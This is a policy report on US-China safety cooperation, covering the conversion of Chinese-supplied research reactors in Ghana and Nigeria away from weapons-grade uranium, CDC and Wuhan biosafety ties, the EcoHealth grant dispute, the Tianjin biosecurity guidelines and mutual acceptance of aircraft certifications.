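The two countries also worked together on a small reactor that China had sold abroad. The Miniature Neutron Source Reactor produces about 30 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as a large domestic boiler. Scientists use it to train students and to identify the elements in a sample by making them briefly radioactive. China built four for itself and sold one each to Ghana, Nigeria, Iran, Pakistan and Syria, according to *HEU Removal from MNSR Reactors* (Bolshinsky and Hintze, 2024).

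The reactors were a security risk because their fuel was about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent. Specialists call uranium highly enriched above 20 percent, and at 90 percent it is weapons-grade. Research reactors often stand on university campuses with few guards, and fresh highly enriched uranium is safe to handle and hard to detect once stolen.

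Each core held only about 1.1 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Hiroshima bomb, which had the simplest design and the one terrorists would be most likely to copy, used about 64 kilograms. Nobody could have built such a weapon from one core, but a group collecting material from several places could have added the uranium to its stock.

In 2009 American and Chinese officials agreed at a meeting in Beijing to replace the fuel. Over the next year they worked out a deal, which Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress describe in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*. The United States would pay $1.7 million and build a test facility in China, where engineers could run each new core at almost no power before shipping it. In return, China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied.

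China supplied the fuel and much of the labour, but it evidently did not pay for everything. Nuclear Engineering International put the cost of the conversion in Ghana alone at more than $20 million, and a table in *Completion of Ghana’s MNSR Conversion from HEU to LEU* (Odoi, Aboh and colleagues, 2017) lists financial support from both the United States and the IAEA.

### How less enriched fuel can do the same work

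A reactor operator will not accept a conversion that ruins the reactor for research, so the designers had to maintain the flow of neutrons where scientists place their samples while using much less enriched fuel in a core of the same size. Odoi, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Conversion of International MNSR*, worked out how to do this for Ghana's reactor with engineers from the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. The total uranium figures below are the mass of uranium-235 divided by the enrichment.

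| | Original core | Planned new core |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 90.2% | 12.5% |
| Uranium-235 | 998 g | 1,358 g |
| Total uranium | 1,107 g | 10,863 g |
| Fuel pins | 344 | 348 |
| Power | 30 kW | 34 kW |

The planned core holds 9.8 times as much uranium as the old one, and 36 percent more uranium-235. The extra uranium fits because the new fuel is much denser. The old pins contained a uranium-aluminium compound spread through aluminium, with about 0.95 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. The new pins contain uranium dioxide pellets with about 9.3 grams per cubic centimetre, also 9.8 times as much.

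The core needs extra uranium-235 because most of the added uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and seldom splits. Even with the extra uranium-235, the flow of neutrons would have dropped at the old power level, so the designers raised the power by 13 percent.

The engineers later settled on 13 percent enrichment, which let them use 335 pins. If each pin holds the same weight of uranium as in the earlier plan, the finished core contains about 10,460 grams of uranium (nine and a half times the original amount) and almost exactly the planned amount of uranium-235.

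The reactor now holds more uranium-235 than before, but thieves could not use it in a bomb without first enriching it, which takes an industrial plant. The conversion does less to stop a government that already has such a plant. Fuel at 13 percent would give that government a useful head start on enrichment, although 10 kilograms of uranium is a small amount.

### From Beijing to Ghana and Nigeria

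Chinese engineers started by converting a reactor in China. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress date the conversion to 2016, but Zhang, writing in March of that year, says it was complete in 2015.

Ghana came next and needed help from several more countries. China made the fuel, tested the core and sent a team to load it. American laboratories supplied computer codes, training and containers for the new fuel. A Czech company provided a cask for the old core, and a Russian company provided the equipment to lift the core out and arranged the aircraft. Ghanaian staff prepared the site and submitted more than twenty documents to their own regulator.

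They shut the reactor down in July 2016 and removed the old core that August. The Chinese team arrived in Accra on 3 July 2017, and the reactor restarted ten days later. On 27 August a cargo plane carried the old core to China, with stops in Morocco and Russia, and the fuel went to the China Institute of Atomic Energy.

Nigeria was a more urgent case because of Boko Haram, the jihadist group active in the country's north. Officials feared that the group might get hold of the uranium, according to *Chinese Leadership in Nuclear Security* (2019), a paper from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre. Nigerian specialists had practised on a training facility in Ghana, and the lifting equipment also came from Ghana. According to Bolshinsky and Hintze, the equipment reached Kaduna airport at three in the morning on 23 October 2018, the team had removed and packed the core by six in the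 evening, and an IAEA inspector had sealed the cask by ten.

Much of that speed probably came from using people, tools and procedures that had already been through the conversion in Ghana. There, the old core had sat in temporary storage for about six weeks before workers packed it for transport. The Nigerian reactor restarted with its new fuel on 2 November, and its old core reached China on 6 December. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors*, the reactor had been the last of Africa's eleven operating research reactors to use highly enriched fuel.

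The programme has since slowed or stopped. In June 2020 the reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria still had their original fuel, as did one at Shenzhen University that China intended to convert. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress reported at the time that the parties were discussing which reactor to convert next. In August 2024 Bolshinsky and Hintze, who work at the US laboratory in Idaho, described only the cores from Ghana and Nigeria as returned to China. The three remaining reactors abroad were always going to be harder to convert. American laboratories would need permission to work on projects in Iran and Syria, and neither Washington nor Tehran seems likely to give it now.

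### The 2018 restrictions

In October 2018, the same month the team removed the Nigerian core, the Trump administration tightened the rules on civil nuclear exports to China. It changed how the Energy Department licenses transfers of nuclear technology and know-how, and changed export licensing more broadly. American companies could still apply to do some business with China, but much less than before.

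Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, made the case for the change in *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (2019). He argued that the Chinese nuclear industry works as an arm of the state, building plants abroad to gain political influence and acquiring technology by whatever means are available.

Ford relied on two criminal cases as evidence of theft. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted Chinese military hackers for taking Westinghouse's negotiating plans and technical specifications for its AP1000 reactor. In 2016 the department indicted China General Nuclear, a state-owned company, and an engineer named Allen Ho for conspiring to obtain American know-how illegally. Ho pleaded guilty and went to prison. The company had not responded to the indictment when Ford spoke, so no court had tested the charge against it.

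The military argument concerned submarines and ships. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government expects civilian institutions to make their technology available to the armed forces. Ford cited published research in which Chinese naval institutes and shipbuilders used American and other Western software to design marine reactors. China General Nuclear was working with a naval shipbuilder on floating power plants, which Ford thought could supply China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. He also said China's submarine reactors were decades behind those of NATO countries. Such a gap would give China a strong reason to divert technology, but it also suggests diversion had not yet achieved much.

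Pan accepts that the risks of theft and diversion are real but thinks they have drawn attention away from the rest of the history. He says that China acquired the American technology in its reactors through formal collaboration with companies and national laboratories, and that the United States gained a market for its reactors, insight into China's nuclear complex and an end to Chinese sales of nuclear goods without international safeguards. He favours a cautious revival of cooperation, limited to technologies that are not yet commercial and have little military use.

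Both men have a point about the AP1000, since Westinghouse was selling the technology legally while hackers were stealing it. Their main disagreement is over whether the United States can separate safe subjects from dangerous ones. Pan believes it can. Ford said the risks had proved far harder to reduce than Washington had expected, though he did not call for an end to all dealings.

Ford's argument is strongest against the sale of reactor technology, which the Chinese navy might want, and much weaker against the training centre. If the China Atomic Energy Authority passes on what it learns there to the military sites it also regulates, those sites will guard their weapons material better, which the United States wanted from the beginning. The argument is also weak against the reactor conversions, which removed weapons-grade uranium from two countries and taught China little about propulsion.

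One of Ford's complaints could support more safety cooperation. He warned that Chinese companies were building reactors faster than regulators could supervise them and had cut corners in design and testing. That is a good reason not to buy a Chinese reactor, but an accident in China would be just as serious after American companies stopped selling there, and Chinese regulators would still need expertise.

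American suspicion has since spread from exports to scientific contact. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a House committee on China had accused the Energy Department of collaborating in ways that helped Chinese nuclear weapons work. The newspaper also described a bill that would require the department to set up a pool of specialists to counter spying on employees who travel abroad for laboratory exchanges.

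## Biosafety training and disease surveillance

Critics of cooperation on disease could point to a possible laboratory accident, whereas critics of the nuclear exchanges could accuse China of theft. When a new coronavirus began spreading in Wuhan in late 2019, American public health staff were working in Beijing. A laboratory in Texas had trained scientists from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and an American nonprofit had passed federal research money to the institute. Within months, officials in Washington were investigating the Texas laboratory and the nonprofit.

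### American disease experts in Beijing

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) opened its Beijing office in 2003, the year of the epidemic of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that had emerged in southern China. China's influenza surveillance system then had only eight laboratories and 31 hospitals. Shu, Song and colleagues (2019) write in *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* that its data were too late, incomplete and inaccurate to be of much use.

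In this kind of surveillance network, doctors at selected hospitals take samples from patients with flu-like symptoms, and local laboratories test the samples for the genetic material of influenza viruses. Scientists at the Chinese National Influenza Center in Beijing then examine the viruses for drug resistance, for changes that would make a vaccine less effective, and for animal viruses that have infected a human.

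The two countries signed agreements in 2004 and 2007 to improve this system. China paid for most of the expansion, including the equivalent of $46 million in 2009 alone, and the United States mainly contributed expertise. From September 2007, the US CDC kept an influenza specialist in China, supported by one to three local employees. Fifteen people from the Chinese centre trained in Atlanta, some for a month and some for a year and a half. With American support, the centre then lectured 2,320 staff across the country and gave practical training to 450 laboratory specialists.

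By 2014 the network had 408 laboratories and was collecting about twelve times as many samples a year as in 2006. Among local laboratories that took a national proficiency test, the number that got every result right rose from 27 of 31 in 2008 to 356 of 371 in 2013. That year, the centre reported the first human infection with H7N9, a bird flu virus, to the World Health Organization (WHO) within a week of receiving the sample, and shared the virus with foreign laboratories.

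Shu and colleagues worked for the agencies they were assessing, so their account is likely to be generous. Its most useful detail is that the two agencies agreed at the outset that China's national programme would soon take over whatever the collaboration added. As with the nuclear training centre, the Chinese side could continue the work without American money.

The second part of the American effort was training field epidemiologists, who trace outbreaks to their source. US CDC has helped run a two-year course for them since 2004. These relationships were also useful outside China. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, China had the resources to respond but little experience with the disease. *Global Disease Detection*, a review of the programme that funded the 2007 agreement, credits the existing partnership with enabling American and Chinese scientists to work together in Sierra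 Leone.

### The cuts before the pandemic

By December 2019 the Beijing office had lost more than two-thirds of its staff. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) reports figures for the main programmes. The third row below is the remainder.

| Programme | Before the cuts | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health protection | 4 American, 10 Chinese | 0 American, 5 Chinese |
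| HIV/AIDS | 1 American, 10 Chinese | none |
| All other work | 3 American, 19 Chinese | 3 American, 6 Chinese |
| Total | 8 American, 39 Chinese | 3 American, 11 Chinese |

The global health protection team trained China's outbreak investigators. One of its American members was an epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency. She left in July 2019 and the Trump administration eliminated her post, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*.

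Sources disagree on when the decline began. Greenberg dates the total of 47 to March 2019, which would mean the office lost 33 people in nine months. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* dates that total to January 2017 and puts most of the cuts in the two years before March 2020. Two other American agencies that had helped build scientific ties or fight disease in China, the National Science Foundation and the Agency for International Development, closed their Beijing offices in 2018 and 2019.

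Politics was only part of the reason. An American official told Reuters that the White House had pushed agencies to stop funding programmes in China because it saw the relationship as one-sided. But Greenberg found that the money Congress had provided for disease detection worldwide after the Ebola epidemic, about $600 million, ran out in 2019. US CDC had already planned to concentrate on ten countries, not including China. The agency attributed the loss of the epidemiologist's post to China's "excellent technical capability". If that was the real reason, the United States lost a source of information because the training had worked so well.

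### Whether the cuts cost early warning

Several officials told Reuters that the missing staff might have helped China respond sooner and given Washington more information about what was coming. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US CDC, also thought earlier warning was possible. This is plausible because an epidemiologist who works in the same building as Chinese colleagues can hear about a strange cluster of pneumonia before any government announces it.

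Scott McNabb, a former US CDC epidemiologist, disagreed and blamed Chinese censorship. A Wuhan doctor first raised the alarm on 30 December, and local officials accused him of spreading rumours. The Chinese government declared an emergency on 20 January. An American in Beijing could have reported only what Chinese colleagues knew and were willing to say, and those colleagues had good reason to be careful.

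The influenza network could identify any type of influenza, but a coronavirus would have tested negative, so the quick report of H7N9 in 2013 doesn't settle whether the cuts delayed warning of the pandemic. The United States still had a country director and an influenza specialist in Beijing when the pandemic began. The cuts probably removed a chance of learning something a few days or weeks earlier, but nobody can say how large that chance was.

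### What remains of the Beijing office

The US CDC's office in China is still open. In May 2026 Wang Jianwei, the director of China's disease control agency, met the office's departing acting director, Jeanette Rainey, and thanked her for work on surveillance and epidemiology training, according to China CDC's *Director Wang Jianwei Meets with Dr. Jeanette Rainey* (2026). Her deputy, Earl Bradbury, promised to support further technical exchanges. The US CDC's *China factsheet* of March 2026 lists projects on rapid response teams, tuberculosis and the early detection of animal diseases that infect people. The two agencies have held regular online exchanges since early in the pandemic. The US CDC also describes a workshop in Beijing where its staff joined more than 100 Chinese mentors of field epidemiologists.

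Capability, contact and official joint work have therefore all survived, although the joint work is much smaller than it was. The latest threat to it is American policy on global health in general. In *US CDC's global health work hangs in the balance*, Jerving (2026) reports staff cuts, closed programmes and the American withdrawal from WHO. The withdrawal could affect the influenza work in particular, because China reported H7N9 to WHO and shared the virus with WHO's laboratory network.

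### Training for the Wuhan laboratory

Laboratories that study dangerous germs work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 4, the highest, staff typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply, and engineers maintain the systems that filter outgoing air and sterilise waste. A badly maintained filter can be as dangerous as a spilled sample, so the engineers need training as much as the scientists do.

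The Galveston National Laboratory, at the University of Texas Medical Branch, helped the Wuhan institute prepare to open a level 4 laboratory. According to the Galveston laboratory's *The Galveston National Lab and Wuhan Institute of Virology* (2020), the relationship began in 2013 and grew out of a dialogue between the two countries' science academies. The directors of the two laboratories, James Le Duc and Yuan Zhiming, described exchanges of staff for biosafety training, building maintenance and joint research in *Network for safe and secure labs* (2018), published in the journal *Science*. They concluded that they had succeeded in "transferring proven best practices" to Wuhan.

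The formal training was modest. Ephraim Wernick, a lawyer for the University of Texas, itemised it for the US Department of Education in August 2020. In Wernick (2020), *UT System Supplemental Response to Department of Education April 24, 2020 Notice*, the list consists mainly of:

- an online course in 2013 on the quality of data from animal studies, of which foreign participants could attend only the first day;
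- a short course for one Wuhan employee in April and May 2016, on building management and general containment practice;
- two and a half days in April 2018 on running level 3 laboratories, for a Chinese delegation that included two Wuhan scientists.

Wernick also lists six postdoctoral fellows and two visiting scientists, most of whom studied viruses such as Zika and West Nile. One of them, Han Xia, spent three years at Galveston, took a post at the Wuhan institute and returned for the 2018 course. People probably gained far more tacit knowledge from long stays like hers than from the courses. Wernick had reason to play down the ties, but he gave the department dates, names and more than 141,000 numbered pages of supporting documents.

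### The EcoHealth grant

Separately, in 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan institute. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later audited this grant and two others. The three awards totalled about $8.0 million, of which EcoHealth passed $1.8 million to eight organisations, according to the audit report, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*.

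Some of the work involved chimeras, viruses that scientists make by combining parts of different viruses. Scientists used them to learn which bat viruses might infect people, but a chimera could grow better or cause worse disease than the viruses it came from. Experiments that give a germ new or stronger abilities are called gain-of-function research. In October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for the kinds of gain-of-function research most likely to make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous.

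NIH decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover EcoHealth's project, but it required EcoHealth to stop the experiments and tell NIH if a chimera grew more than ten times better than the original virus. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), NIH left this condition out of the 2017 award by mistake, required immediate notice but not an automatic stop in 2018, and omitted the condition from the 2019 renewal because it judged the new work to be outside its policy on such research.

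EcoHealth submitted its report for the grant's fifth year in August 2021, though it was due in September 2019. NIH found that an experiment in the report may have crossed the tenfold limit. EcoHealth replied that this was the same experiment it had reported in 2018. NIH's experts doubted that, so in November 2021 the agency asked for the original laboratory notebooks, which were in Wuhan.

EcoHealth had no copies of the requested records. It forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute and received nothing. NIH then found that EcoHealth's contract with the institute lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. The inspector general also blamed NIH for waiting almost two years to follow up on the late report, and took no position on what the experiment had shown.

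### How past ties became a liability

The dispute over the notebooks took place during a much larger argument about the origin of COVID-19. The virus may have passed to people from animals or escaped during research in Wuhan, and neither explanation has been proved. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) favours a laboratory incident, while Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* calls that theory unsupported in its title. The evidence against EcoHealth concerns how it managed a grant. Democratic staff on the House committee that investigated EcoHealth concluded that it had behaved questionably but had not caused the pandemic.

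The American government began acting against the project long before it had examined that evidence:

- In April 2020 NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute while it reviewed allegations of a leak, and five days later it ended the whole grant. The inspector general later found this termination improper.
- In July 2020 NIH restored the grant but suspended all work under it. It also told EcoHealth to arrange for outsiders to inspect the Wuhan institute and find out whether staff had possessed the virus before December 2019.
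- In August 2022 NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant because the notebooks had never come.
- In July 2023 HHS suspended the institute from federal funding. NIH had by then sought documents for more than three years, according to Anchorage Daily News' *U.S. cuts funding to Wuhan lab embroiled in pandemic probes* (2023). The institute did not contest the decision, and that September HHS debarred it, which makes it ineligible for federal grants and contracts, for ten years.
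- In January 2025 HHS debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years.

Galveston also came under suspicion, although its staff had been teaching safety. In April 2020 the Education Department demanded records of what it called "substantial contractual relations" with the Wuhan laboratory (U.S. Department of Education, *Investigation and Record Request/University of Texas System*). Two years later Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, wrote to Le Duc about his "compromising connections" with Chinese institutes (Office of Rep. Roy, 2022).

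Roy was responding to a memorandum that the two laboratories had signed in October 2017. Under its terms, everything they exchanged was confidential, and either side could ask the other to destroy "secret files" without keeping backups, according to *Wuhan lab can delete data in 'explosive' legal agreement with U.S. lab*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit that investigates risky virus research. The Texas university called the clause poorly drafted, accepted responsibility and ended its agreements that contained such terms. It told U.S. Right to Know that nobody had ever asked for records to be destroyed and that Galveston had destroyed none. It also said the two laboratories had never done joint research on coronaviruses.

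A suspected accident can therefore make past cooperation look like complicity, even when it was meant to prevent accidents. The people involved then need records to defend themselves. EcoHealth could not show whether it had reported one experiment or two, because it had never obtained the notebooks. Galveston had kept its files, but the memorandum made it look as if it might not have. Both could easily have avoided these problems when they signed their agreements, but could not fix them afterwards. Officials who use the AI incident channel should expect that, after a serious accident, investigators will read their messages for signs of complicity.

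Shi Zhengli, the Wuhan institute's leading coronavirus researcher, denied that her laboratory had deleted data. "Even if we gave them all the records," she said, critics would still allege a cover-up. She may be right about the most determined critics, but NIH could have used the notebooks to answer its much narrower question about the two reports.

Cutting ties arguably also made the truth harder to find. The Wuhan institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years and stopped only after the outbreak. NIH had already halted the funding when it asked for notebooks, so it had little left to offer or withhold. However, Le Duc's experience suggests that friendlier contact would not have worked either. He sent Yuan questions about possible infections and safety lapses and "never received a response", according to U.S. Right to Know's *‘What would Jim do?’*. Years of cooperation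 had given both Americans some access to Wuhan in normal times, but that access failed once an honest answer might have been damaging.

Le Duc later listed what an investigation should examine, including air handling, waste treatment, staff illness and the handling of bat samples. He thought an accident would have been more likely in a level 2 or level 3 laboratory than in the level 4 laboratory that drew most attention. If so, much of the help with building and running the level 4 laboratory would not have reached the laboratories with the greatest risk.

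### New limits on research funding

In May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, in which he blamed the Biden administration for allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. The order directed agencies to stop funding such research by foreign entities in "countries of concern", a category that includes China, or in other countries without adequate oversight. The funding ban also covers other life-science research in those countries that could reasonably threaten public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy on risky research.

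The replacement took more than a year. On 28 July 2026 the administration released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), under which some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the policy restricts two categories, dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern". Earlier rules depended on a limited list of germs, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the work. It also adds reporting requirements and independent assessments for some projects, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

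Under the EcoHealth arrangement, NIH had to rely on a laboratory in another country to report when the laboratory had crossed a limit. A funding ban avoids that weakness, but American funders lose the legal right to see records that comes with a grant. That right had some value before the outbreak but proved useless in Wuhan afterward.

The ban applies to research money, and safety training can be separate from research, so in principle an American engineer could still teach Chinese colleagues how to maintain air filters. But after what happened to Galveston, a university lawyer might well advise against it.

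### The Tianjin guidelines

Experts from the two countries still cooperated on biosafety during the worst of the dispute by writing the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for the conduct of scientists and their institutions. The guidelines began as a paper by Tianjin University scholars that China and Pakistan submitted to a 2016 conference of the Biological Weapons Convention.

In January 2021, Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security began intensive work on a new version with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies. The Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* records that the three organizations stayed in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. They held two workshops, gathered comments from scientists in more than 20 countries and finished in July 2021.

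The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines, and China's ambassador to the United Nations circulated them there in September 2021 (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021). The South China Morning Post reported that a senior Chinese diplomat also promoted them at a treaty meeting in Geneva while China and the United States were arguing over the origin of COVID-19.

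The experts could agree partly because the principles are general and voluntary. Under them, scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes, obey the law and guard against misuse, and institutions should take responsibility for preventing misuse. A laboratory could accept all of this without changing how it approves experiments or who can see its notebooks. The EcoHealth condition, by contrast, set a precise limit, which led to a bitter dispute as soon as someone tried to check compliance.

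There is little evidence that the Tianjin guidelines have changed what laboratories do. The InterAcademy Partnership cites talks at international conferences and scientific associations that have sent the guidelines to their members, which shows that people have heard of them. It hopes the guidelines will follow the example of The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists, which professional associations built into their training. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the chemical weapons treaty, had commissioned and backed the Hague guidelines. The biological weapons treaty has only a small support unit, so even if the treaty's members endorsed the Tianjin guidelines, universities and funders would have to put them into practice.

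## Mutual acceptance of aircraft safety approvals

Unlike the Tianjin guidelines, aircraft safety regulations are precise, and regulators can ground a plane that doesn't comply. Testing a new airliner takes years, and if every country repeated the tests before its airlines could buy the plane, manufacturers would spend a great deal of money and learn little. Countries that trade in aircraft therefore use mutual acceptance, in which one regulator relies, in whole or in part, on another's safety findings.

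The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) have cooperated since at least March 1986, the date of a memorandum on technical cooperation in the United Nations' *No. 39959. United States of America and China* (2005). Their arrangement is the most detailed the two countries have made on safety.

### Approval at home and abroad

When a company designs an aircraft, the regulator in its own country decides which safety rules apply, checks the company's tests and calculations against them, and issues a type certificate if the design complies. The factory needs a separate production approval, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

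Certification can take a long time even for a variant of a familiar model. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX 7 in August 2026 after almost a decade, according to Xinhua's *U.S. aviation authority certifies Boeing 737 MAX-7 after nearly decade-long review* (2026). FAA staff carried out or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls and crew alerts. They also required Boeing to prevent the engine inlet from overheating, because the heat could have weakened the structure around it.

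To sell the aircraft abroad, the manufacturer needs a second approval, called validation. *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), agreed between the FAA and the CAAC, defines the two regulators' roles. The home regulator, called the certificating authority, forwards the manufacturer's application, states that the design meets the importing country's rules, and remains responsible for the design. The importing regulator, called the validating authority, can set extra conditions and examine the parts of the design it considers risky before issuing its own approval. It can also order corrective action if the aircraft has problems in service.

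Regulators authorise outside engineers, including manufacturers' employees, to make some findings on their behalf. The FAA and the CAAC accept the work of each other's delegates, so an importing regulator may be relying on a judgement made by an employee of the company selling the plane.

### From 1991 to the 2005 agreement

The first agreement on aircraft approvals, in 1991, was one-sided. China accepted nearly every category of American aviation product while the United States accepted no Chinese designs, according to Huang's (2019) *中美《适航实施程序》解读*, a Chinese-language commentary on the later procedures. The United States promised to recognise Chinese approvals only once the FAA had confirmed that China's system produced equivalent results. From 1995 China negotiated some exceptions, but until 2017 these covered only aeroplanes weighing up to 5,670 kilograms, small commuter aircraft and five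 kinds of equipment. Under these exceptions, the FAA certified the Y-12, a 19-seat turboprop, in 1995.

The two governments signed a broader agreement, the *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety*, on 20 October 2005. It required the regulators to first study each other's standards and systems in a particular field, such as aircraft design, maintenance or flight simulators. If they judged the two systems sufficiently equivalent, they would write procedures for accepting each other's findings in that field, but the agreement did not oblige the FAA to accept any Chinese design.

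The agreement's commercial purpose was explicit. Its preamble mentions the cost to industry of redundant inspections and tests. The day before the signing, a US trade agency granted China $1.26 million for air safety training in a deal that would also promote trade, according to Xinhua's *China, US sign aviation agreement* (2005).

### Shadow certification and the ARJ21

Before accepting Chinese airliners, the FAA wanted to see the CAAC certify one. In a shadow certification, as the FAA (2018) explains in answers to manufacturers' questions, its staff observe a foreign regulator applying its own country's rules to a domestic design. They want to find out whether the regulator is good enough for the FAA to enter into an agreement with it, much as a school inspector sits at the back of a classroom to assess the teacher. The aircraft itself gets no American approval from the exercise. (The same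 method could let one country assess another's AI testers without getting access to the AI model.)

Direct observation is useful because certification rules leave a lot to the engineer's judgement. An engineer has to decide whether a test represented the worst realistic conditions, or whether to believe a manufacturer's estimate of how often a part will fail. These decisions rely on tacit knowledge, which an observer can judge better by watching the engineer argue with a manufacturer than by reading the final report.

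The test case was the ARJ21, a regional jet with about 90 seats built by the state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC). The FAA observed its certification from 2010 to 2014. Huang writes that the exercise brought no direct positive result and that the CAAC then set up a working group to address the remaining issues. The CAAC certified the jet in December 2014 and a Chinese airline began flying it in 2016, but the FAA never approved it.

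This accounts for most of the twelve years between the 2005 agreement and the procedures of 2017. Negotiations started only in 2007, the FAA spent four years observing the ARJ21 without reaching the finding China wanted, and the two sides spent three more years on the unresolved issues. The deadlock ended when the FAA dropped shadow certification as a condition and opened the agreement to every category of Chinese aircraft. The change was part of a reorganisation, under way in its certification service since 2009, to let staff spend their time where the risk was greatest.

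The new procedures took effect on 17 October 2017. The FAA announced them shortly before President Trump travelled to China with representatives of about 40 companies, and Boeing executives were on the provisional list, according to the South China Morning Post's *US and China forge deal for mutual recognition of aircraft safety approvals*. The trip may well have influenced the timing, but it is a less convincing explanation for the policy, because the FAA had signed agreements with the European and Canadian regulators only a month earlier (AIN, *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation*).

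### What each side accepts, and what it can still examine

Under the 2017 procedures, each regulator can submit any type of civil aircraft, engine or propeller to the other. How closely the other regulator examines a product depends on how familiar it is and on fifteen risk factors, which the regulators call safety elements. These include unusual uses of existing technology, exemptions from normal rules and known problems with similar aircraft.

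| Route | Typical use | What the importing regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, many repairs, some replacement parts | Nothing, since the home regulator's approval is enough |
| Streamlined validation | A major change that involves no safety element | Issues its own approval without a technical review |
| Limited technical validation | A design or major change that involves at least one safety element | Reviews the areas concerned |
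| Full technical validation | The first product of its kind from the other country | Reviews whatever it thinks necessary |

Three of the safety elements depend on lists that each regulator draws up for the other:

- Special emphasis items are subjects on which the accepted ways of showing compliance are still changing and involve judgement, so the importing regulator wants to know how the manufacturer handled them.
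- Significant standards differences are rules that differ so much between the countries that a manufacturer may have to change the design or the manuals.
- Areas for further technical confidence building are subjects on which the importing regulator does not yet fully trust the other regulator's findings.

Some differences are easy to overcome. China's list of standards differences requires maintenance instructions in Chinese, but the CAAC accepts English ones for now, according to the FAA's *Obtaining Certification Approval from China*. A regulator that has not drawn up a list of differences cannot apply that safety element, which stops it from inventing an objection halfway through a project.

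The FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017), dated six weeks after the procedures took effect, shows how far it trusted the CAAC by listing the rules on which it still wanted more confidence. For large aeroplanes, the list includes every rule on flight performance and handling, every rule on electrical wiring, and most rules on engines and equipment. The exceptions include seats, emergency exits and cabin fire protection, and the FAA was also more willing to rely on Chinese findings about structural strength. For helicopters, engines and propellers, the FAA put off drawing up a list until it had fully reviewed a first Chinese application.

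The procedures do restrain the importing regulator. Its managers must approve a work plan for the review, its staff must justify re-examining any finding, and the home regulator can hold them to the plan. The confidence list should also shrink as evidence accumulates that the importing regulator rarely finds gaps in the home regulator's work. But the CAAC can gather that evidence only if Chinese manufacturers submit aircraft for review, and a long list gives them a reason not to.

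Huang recognised this imbalance in 2019, noting that American products could pass through the Chinese system quickly because of their long record, while Chinese products would face extensive American reviews for a long time. In Huang's view, the FAA had moved its checks from the start of the relationship to each individual project. Equal treatment on paper did not make it technically easier to export a Chinese airliner.

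### Settling disagreements

If the regulators disagree about what a rule means, the one that issued it decides. Project staff try to settle other disputes first. Unresolved disputes go to the heads of the local offices, then to the division directors, and finally to the heads of the two certification departments. The regulators have no outside arbitrator, so a disagreement between the department heads can continue indefinitely.

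Either side can end the procedures with 60 days' notice, but work completed before then remains valid, so an airline would not lose the right to fly its existing planes if relations between the two governments broke down. The regulators also agreed to tell each other about changes to their systems and to check samples of each other's approvals, so that neither has to rely indefinitely on its 2017 assessment of the other.

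Delay is harder to control. The importing regulator has 35 working days to complete a streamlined validation after receiving a complete application and the fees. The FAA gives no estimate for technical validations, because their length depends on how much the regulator decides to review. A regulator under political pressure could therefore delay an aircraft's approval for years without formally refusing it, and outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from caution.

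### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious test came less than two years after the procedures took effect, when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia the previous October, killing 189. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the software's safety assessment, and the CAAC, like other importing regulators, had relied on the result.

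The CAAC grounded the MAX the next day, before any other national regulator and two days before the FAA. Two similar crashes of a new model in less than five months were reason enough to stop flying it, although some observers suspected a political motive because the US and China were in a trade war. Most other regulators quickly grounded it too.

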